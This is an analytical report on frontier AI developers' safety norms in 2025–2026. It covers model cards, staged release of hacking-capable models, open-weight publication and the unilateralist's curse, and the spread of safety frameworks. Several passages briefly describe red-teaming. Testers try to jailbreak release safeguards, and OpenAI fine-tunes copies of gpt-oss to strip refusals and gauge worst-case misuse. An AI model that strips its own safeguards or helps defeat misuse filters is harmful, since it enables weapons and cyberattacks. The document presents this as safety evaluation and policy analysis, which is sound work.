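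All three companies resumed publishing cards promptly with later flagship models. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google and xAI did the same in November with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. The norm could have kept weakening, because three leading developers had loosened it within four months. Their return to prompt publication suggests that the criticism worked, or at least that a card takes too little effort to be worth arguing over. It also helped that outsiders can spot a missing card far more easily than a skipped test.

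Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Model cards published on time are therefore no longer good evidence of an informal norm. Anthropic supported the law, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has counted Anthropic's role in it among nine decisions that hurt the company commercially.

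Some developers still publish far more than they have to. In April 2026 Anthropic issued a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's first card for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

A long safety document can make important details easy to miss. When Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, in June, the safety document ran to 319 pages. Deep inside it was a safeguard that covertly limited how far people could use the model for AI research (Fortune, 2026). This set off a backlash among researchers, and critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reversal the day after the launch. A handful of determined readers were enough to change the policy, though few users will ever read a document that long.

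### Mythos and the return of delay

In 2026 developers began to hold models back again, this time because the models had become good at breaking into computers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a known vulnerability in Windows.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had models of this class in February. In April, the company announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. About 150 organizations received access, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Before a wider release, Anthropic wanted safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", according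 to a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on June 9. It has the same underlying architecture as Mythos 5, another new model. According to Quartz, Fable 5 has classifiers, filters that block answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 runs without some of these filters and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

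Amodei says the wait used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the claim that it also gave companies time to strengthen their systems. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. But in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. A leading developer that holds back a model can therefore give defenders a head start of several months, but not much more.

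The wait also did not settle whether the filters were good enough. American and British government testers and outside organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. Yet three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The government apparently believed that it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Anthropic suspended both models. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic described new safeguards and said that the government had approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26. The suspension is not evidence that a norm held, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

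### Did OpenAI and Google follow?

OpenAI has a similar system of tiers. Only vetted researchers, governments and companies get unrestricted access to its most capable models for cybersecurity. But OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing, so Anthropic's public example can't have prompted it.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It cited a danger in its own model rather than a rival's conduct. Anthropic said at the same time that it had no plans to release a model stronger than Mythos 5, which it called Model 2.

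It was, however, using Model 2 "heavily" inside the company for coding and generating data. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic could reach AGI first if everyone else paced their work and it didn't pause internally. Withholding a model from customers protects people from its misuse, but it does little to slow the race if the company's own engineers use the model every day. Withholding it may even help the company, because competitors can't train their models on outputs they never see.

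Google followed on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was at first available only to selected cybersecurity teams through Google's Fairwind Program. The program has more than 650 partners, who must pass background checks, accept logging of their use and not share their access, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google promised a general release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026).

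On November 10, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses and consumers could all use the model. The restriction had lasted 13 days, whereas the public got a Mythos-class model two months after Anthropic's announcement and four months after Anthropic first had one. Two weeks is enough time to adjust a filter, but many organizations need longer to repair their software.

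Google may have released Carbon after a short wait because it already had good safeguards, or because it had already given defenders earlier models to work with. Competition might also have been a reason. When Google announced Carbon, the model led an independent ranking with 59 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a small lead would have been worth little if Google had waited four months to sell the model.

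All three developers thus gave vetted defenders special access to cyber-capable models within the same year, but there is little sign that they influenced one another's decisions. They faced the same danger and had the same government to consider. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* notes that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release model testing.

Developers also have commercial reasons to stage access to cyber-capable models. A developer whose model helped criminals break into a bank would lose customers, and early access is an attractive offer to large companies. A brief restriction also sacrifices little publicity, since Google got its headlines about first place while hardly anyone could use Carbon. Staged access is therefore likely to last in some form, but the length of each stage is much less secure, because every extra week gives rivals time to catch up.

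### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The existing filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the company's delay in training its next model.

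This restraint is more demanding than a staged release, because it covers a whole class of models and has no end date. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That delay partly addresses the complaint about Model 2, since it limits the company's own use of a model as well as its customers'.

The pause has no obvious immediate commercial reason. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and new shareholders don't usually welcome postponed products. But the company can still sell the models it has already released, and a serious case of misuse would hurt it more now that it is listed.

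No major rival had publicly announced a matching pause by December 5, but it was too early to judge whether any would follow. Rivals may not want to match it. Amodei says that competitors sometimes promote their own models by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. They could do the same if Anthropic tightens its filters against hacking.

Any rivals that wanted to match the pause would have trouble knowing what standard to apply. Amodei gave no public measure of how good a filter must be before releases resume, so Anthropic alone decides when its standard has been met.

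## Why has the restraint on publishing model weights been hard to keep?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't undo the release, because copies spread to computers it doesn't control. A developer can correct some other lapses by withdrawing a model it released too early, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, or by publishing a forgotten system card late. Retaliation works poorly against publishing weights because, although rivals would notice within hours, punishing the publisher wouldn't remove any copies.

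The norm also fails if even one company breaks it. If four companies keep the weights of their dangerous models private and a fifth publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the four companies' restraint no longer protects anyone from misuse of that capability.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, in which several people who care about the common good can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if the action seems worthwhile. If it is harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen, even if the group's average judgment is sound.

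Suppose five developers each have a model whose weights would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the risk and publishing. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each developer's chance of error and *N* is the number of developers. With ten developers, the chance is 65%. Developers face the decision again with each generation of models. Over three generations, five developers would have a 79% chance of at least one mistaken publication.

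These numbers are too high if developers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely, since they read the same research. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 10% no matter how many developers there were. But the numbers are too low if some developers publish for commercial reasons, because the calculation covers only developers who mean well.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person be more cautious than they would be if they were deciding alone. A developer that is the only one willing to publish should ask what the others know. In one of their examples, four people do best as a group if each acts only when the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error, instead of merely above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict every group, because rational people would allow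 for it. But AI developers have a reason not to defer to one another, since the rivals urging caution often make money by keeping their own weights private.

### From LLaMA to DeepSeek

Meta first tried a compromise by offering the weights of its LLaMA language models, announced on February 24, 2023, only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Any recipient can end a restricted release like this one by leaking the weights. If a developer gives weights to 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

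Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in June to criticize the release. Six weeks later, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and let most businesses use it for free. It published the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Zuckerberg said then that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Meta therefore gave up little by publishing them, and its free models put pressure on rivals that sold access.

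On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. By the end of the month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on open models and needed a different strategy. In March, he announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

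This is unusually direct evidence that a company behind the frontier changed a leader's policy. Losing customers to R1 probably wasn't why OpenAI changed it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though people do use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for it.

xAI makes a more limited promise. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, and Musk said in February 2025 that it would publish each Grok model once its successor was mature. Grok 2.5 followed in August 2025, six months after Grok 3 came out. Musk then promised Grok 3 in about another six months. A company on that schedule gives away only models that few customers would still pay for.

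### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI planned to publish an open model in early summer 2025. On June 10, Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On July 11, he postponed it again to run more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. Moonshot published Kimi K2, a large open model, the same day. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

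A developer normally tests the model it is about to release, including how often it refuses dangerous requests. That isn't enough for open weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated a skilled, well-funded attacker. The company trained private copies of the larger model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its own o3 model and three open Chinese models.

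The refusals almost disappeared, and the model kept its general abilities. It improved on many biology tests but still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, which also remained below o3's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires much stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area.

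Some of this testing took place before the second delay. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 came out, and so by July 11 at the latest. OpenAI's own comparison with K2 must have come later, so the delay gave OpenAI time to check its model against a new competitor, whatever the original reason for the delay.

That comparison mattered because OpenAI also asked how much its model would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might slightly increase biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

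This reasoning is sensible for one release, but it lets the norm weaken step by step. Suppose every developer is willing to release a model that scores 5 points above the best open one on a test of dangerous ability. After six releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, although no single release was a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. OpenAI also could only test the methods of 2025, while the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

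### Where the developers stand in late 2026

Meta seemed to be retreating from open weights in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it published. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and published a small open model in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). On October 15 it released an open version of Muse Spark. Meta states in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework.

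| Developer | Practice on weights |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Keeps Claude's weights private |
| OpenAI | Sells access to GPT-6; published gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Google | Keeps Gemini's weights private; publishes smaller Gemma models |
| xAI | Sells access to new Grok models; has promised to publish old ones |
| Meta | Published an open version of Muse Spark in October 2026 |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Publish the weights of leading models |

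The companies with the best models publish only smaller or older ones, if any. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a September ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, Raschka finds the first closed model sold to the public that had scored at least as well.

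| Weights published | Model | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 95 |
| November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 175 |

These few releases don't clearly show the gap narrowing since 2024. The gap also grows between releases, since an open model stays the same while its rivals improve. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

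The lag is longer in some dangerous areas. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models are even further behind the models that companies have built but not yet released.

### The case for openness

Some people think publishing weights is the better norm. Anyone who has the weights can run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language and keep using it after its maker stops supporting it. Researchers can study its internal workings as well as its answers. Meta says open releases help safety work advance across the field.

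Openness also limits the power of companies that would otherwise control access to AI, so they have a commercial interest in restricting it. In July 2026, a source close to the US government told Axios that a leading AI lab or one of its allies proposes a ban on open models every three to five months. The Chinese outlet 观察者网 relayed this in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026).

History gives some support to people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede past experience doesn't clearly favor making everyone conform. But one of the examples Bostrom and colleagues give closely resembles publishing model weights. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of crops, and nobody could undo his decision.

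Gan shows that another kind of openness could, in theory, end the race. If three companies publish every finding about how to make models more capable as soon as they have it, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each company's chance of winning the commercial prize then stays at one in three, however fast it works.

Sharing also makes each company take full account of the danger. If one company does more research, it raises the industry's hazard by a third as much as if all three did. It also brings its own finish forward by only a third as much, because the shared frontier depends on everyone's research. The added hazard and the earlier finish are therefore in the same proportion as they would be under a common rule.

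The threshold for accepting a month's delay therefore falls from 8.3% to 0.25%. In the 75% case, the companies choose the same slow pace that the common rule would set, even without the rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If there were no contest for the prize but findings stayed private, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 12%.

### Why real publication falls short

Published weights do not meet Gan's condition, because rivals can use the model without learning how to build the next one. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data.

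Lags restore some of the competition. By Gan's formula, a company that keeps a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 38.5% chance of winning the prize, up from 33.3% without the lead. Private research also restores some competition, because a company that publishes most of its findings can still compete using the ones it withholds.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone to take part, because a single holdout can spoil it. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of keeping a breakthrough secret, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

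Foreign rivals are a further problem because they could read what others publish without publishing anything themselves. Gan notes that limiting publication to one country would require limits on foreign access, which would be difficult for findings that several companies share. The model also covers only the danger that AI will escape its developers' control, and leaves out criminal misuse of the same findings, which is the main reason for withholding weights.

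### How much do followers weaken the leaders' norm?

As long as a developer close behind the leaders publishes its weights, the leaders' restraint can only delay the spread of a capability, but the delay is still useful. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If the lag of six to seven months holds, a downloadable model could match that ability around March or April 2027. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights, defenders would not have had those months of warning.

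The leaders may also have some influence over the length of the lag. A White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling American models (training on their outputs) and of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, a leader can slow them by restricting access to its best models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes safeguards against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October.

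Followers weaken a safety norm more when keeping it costs the leaders money. Suppose a leader considers waiting six months to sell a dangerous model, and a follower will publish an equally capable one in three months regardless. Waiting would then protect the public for only three months, but the leader would still lose six months of sales, and some of its customers may switch to the follower after the third month. Withholding weights, by contrast, protects a leader's sales even if the safety benefit is brief, which is probably why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still withhold the weights of their best models.

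Companies can also exaggerate this pressure, since a close rival is a convenient excuse. DeepSeek's success led OpenAI to give away only a model weaker than its best. Cheap open models might also slow the race by making it less profitable to lead. In Gan's 75% case, if the prize shrinks from half of the industry's potential gains to a quarter, the share of computing power that racing companies put into research falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. This works against the effect described earlier, in which newcomers weaken cooperation by reducing the future profits that it protects. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

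The leaders can't bring the followers into the norm by themselves, and governments have had trouble too. Kimi K3 set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). But a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded, according to Uko (2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Zhou found that, as of October, the US government hadn't put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

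China could do more, because it could stop its companies before they publish. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the authorities imposed these restrictions, the largest group of developers now publishing near the frontier might have to stop, though Meta and Amazon could continue.

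## Did one company's safety framework lead others to write their own?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, and Anthropic presents this as a success for the "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety.

A framework is a set of conditional promises. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it sells the model or, in some cases, trains a stronger one.

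*The current state of RSPs* points out that companies can make the same conditional promise even if they disagree about the danger. The promise is also cheap for a company that doubts the danger will come. For example, if the company sees a 5% chance of ever having to delay a model, and the delay would cost $1 billion, the expected cost of the promise is $50 million. The expected cost is even lower if the company can rewrite the promise before it has to delay a model.

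### From one framework to twelve

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 27, 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul |
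| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI publish frameworks around the time of the Paris summit |

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI instead rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

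All three early adopters tied their tests to growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI planned to test after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the signatories. OpenAI noted at the time that the commitments aligned with steps it had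 already taken. The commitments gave thirteen companies a deadline for publishing their first framework and required little of the three that already had one.

Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments later, bringing the total to twenty. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty have published a framework, six have not, and IBM and Samsung have published something narrower.

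Chinese developers have mostly made only general promises about safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI safety commitments. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, along with Mistral, publish a full safety framework.

### What the companies copied

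METR, the outside evaluator, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found nine common elements. It then checked whether the nine later companies had included them too. The counts below come from the March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Element | Frameworks in March | Frameworks in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
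| Plan for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

By December, six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every company had a plan for revising its policy, but only eight had conditions for halting development. The least common element was a commitment to test models hard enough to bring out their full abilities. Without such testing, a company can fail to notice when a model crosses a threshold.

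These counts don't show how strong each promise is or which dangers it covers. Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation and the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Cohere, which sells to businesses, focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies differ in how much safety margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. They also differ in what they would do about a dangerous model, from pausing its development to deleting its weights.

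### One threshold in three versions

The leading companies all have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. These are the versions METR quoted in 2025:

| Company | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon of mass destruction, and using it | Online resources in 2023 |
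| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Anyone with low to medium resources | More expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the others. If it helped only trained biologists who had little money, it might count under Google DeepMind's definition, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's novice tests. OpenAI's earlier baseline is a little stricter than Anthropic's, because it also counts help that people could already find by 2023 as part of what the model adds.

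All three baselines stay fixed as AI improves, which prevents the step-by-step weakening described in the previous section. Meta instead asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and staying below that threshold could become easier as other tools improve.

Some companies seem to have borrowed more from OpenAI than from Anthropic, which published its framework first. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, uses the same low-to-critical scale as OpenAI. Its medium level covers models that help an existing expert develop a known threat, and its critical level includes models that help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Both definitions closely match OpenAI's 2023 wording. G42 is concerned about people with "introductory biology experience", much as OpenAI had referred to an introductory undergraduate biology course. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble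 Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

### Did Anthropic cause it?

Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, also say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

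The best evidence for Anthropic's influence comes from OpenAI. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) recognized other organizations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic was then the only developer that had published one. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2023) had explained that it was choosing a different name because a model can become much more capable without a large increase in scale. OpenAI was clearly responding to the idea, but it might have acted even without Anthropic.

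OpenAI had begun to tie safety decisions to capability before Anthropic published its safety framework. A joint safety board with Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, and it had reviewed GPT-4. The board ruled only on releases, not on whether to train a model.

Both companies could also have got the idea from METR, then called ARC Evals. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the concept, said that METR had been consulting several parties about it, and predicted that more than one developer would have a policy within a few months. METR's team had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, credits METR's proposal and doesn't mention Anthropic's policy.

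The same few people advised several of the organizations involved. METR credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In September 2023 he was one of Anthropic's outside trustees and an adviser to the British government's AI taskforce. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

Staff moves between companies explain less of why others wrote their own frameworks. The best-known moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic, including those of Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike, a head of safety research who left OpenAI in May 2024. People making those moves would more easily bring ideas to Anthropic than spread them from it, although former colleagues still talk and could pass ideas back.

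### Governments and deadlines

In September 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling", its term for safety frameworks, first. Six companies had responded by October 27, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI announced its coming framework in an update written for the government's summit, and later described the framework as one way of meeting the promises it had made to the White House in July.

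A request alone wasn't enough to get a framework from Meta, which was among the six that answered but published none for another 16 months. The Seoul deadline worked much better. Six of the nine later frameworks came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, whereas an even pace from the Seoul summit to the end of 2025 would have produced about one every two months. METR counted twelve frameworks in March and the same number in December.

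The deadline explains the timing better than anything else does, though the companies that remained may have been less interested in safety to begin with. It's hard to see why admiration for Anthropic would have peaked in one month, 17 months late, and then stopped. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reports progress on the company's promises at earlier summits, also came out just before the Paris summit.

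Companies may also have written frameworks because they were all alarmed by new capabilities. This could explain the first three companies' frameworks, since those companies had some of the most capable models and the most worrying test results. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research on questions about weapons of mass destruction. But alarm explains little about why Cohere, Naver and G42 wrote frameworks, since their models were well behind the frontier.

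Anthropic probably influenced the form of OpenAI's framework, and perhaps hastened it. For most of the later companies, the Seoul promise and its deadline were probably the more immediate cause. But Anthropic may have influenced them indirectly by showing governments that a leading developer was willing to publish such a policy. Without that example, governments might have asked for something vaguer.

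Whether the practice lasts depends partly on why companies adopted it. Those that wrote frameworks to keep up with Anthropic have a reason to keep them strong as long as Anthropic does, while those that wrote them for a summit have less reason once it is over, unless laws provide a new one, as laws in California and the European Union have begun to do.

### How to tell imitation from a common cause

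Dated drafts from OpenAI would be the most useful evidence of whether it imitated Anthropic. If OpenAI had written down thresholds and safeguards before Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic can't have caused it to do so. The case for imitation would be strong if OpenAI's staff first proposed them the week after the announcement and cited Anthropic. The public record includes no such drafts and shows only that OpenAI was "developing" its framework on October 26, about five weeks after the announcement.

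Similarities between frameworks are weaker evidence that one company influenced another than they seem, because METR had published an outline that anyone could use. The outline included limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, evaluations, a planned response and accountability. If two frameworks share those parts, both companies may have followed METR. Stronger evidence would be another company adopting a distinctive feature of Anthropic's policy that METR had not suggested. The numbered safety levels are an obvious candidate, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind adopted them. The match between Microsoft's levels and OpenAI's is informative because a general outline wouldn't have produced such similar wording.

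Researchers could also compare companies that faced a deadline with similar companies that didn't. The Seoul signatories are a poor sample for this because they volunteered, and companies already planning a framework had good reason to sign. The commitment may therefore not account for all twelve frameworks. But eight signatories missed the deadline or published something narrower, so signing didn't guarantee a framework.

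Revisions are a cleaner test of imitation, because Anthropic can change its policy when no summit is near. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy from September 2023 to 2026. If Anthropic adds or drops an unusual requirement and rivals soon do the same without a government asking them to, imitation is the likely cause. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

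In that revision, Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. This would turn the race to the top from a hope into a written rule, though only for Anthropic, which would also judge the evidence.

### Seventeen months is a long time

Adler's main objection in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (*Clear-Eyed AI*, April 2025) is that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler calls this the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices, not just those that care about their reputation. Anthropic often points to its framework as proof that a good example spreads, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months later. Adler wants minimum requirements for everyone alongside competition on safety.

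During its 17-month delay, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, then one of the most capable open models, and no later framework could undo the release. Llama 3.1 may well have been safe to publish, but Meta had not yet told the public what would lead it to withhold a model's weights.

Defenders of the frameworks reply that even weak ones give critics a standard to hold companies to. Before 2023, outsiders could only say that a company seemed careless, but now they and rival companies can compare its conduct with its own published thresholds. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for example, has publicly criticized Anthropic's tests for whether a model can automate AI research. This pressure doesn't depend on who wrote the first framework, and it can make the first company improve too.

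A published framework can hold a company to its promises only if people read it and the promises are specific enough that someone could tell if they were broken. After the Seoul summit, a forum writer observed in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people mostly noticed which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies followed them. This tempts companies to publish weak frameworks, since they get much of the credit just for having one.

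The best practices in the frameworks haven't spread very far either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found a median score of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. If companies were copying one another's best practices, the median would be much closer to that figure.

### Biological safeguards and manipulation

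In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold that would require them. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic says that some companies have since added classifiers similar to its own.

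OpenAI acted soon after Anthropic, but it may not have been following Anthropic's example. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It had also promised in its own framework to add safeguards when that happened. Both companies were seeing similar test results at about the same time, so shared alarm explains this case better than it explains the spread of the frameworks.

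Anthropic also found that it could introduce these safeguards alone at a reasonable cost. It doubts it could do the same with the protections it would want for much more capable models, such as security that could stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model's weights. Companies may therefore have copied the easy part of the frameworks first.

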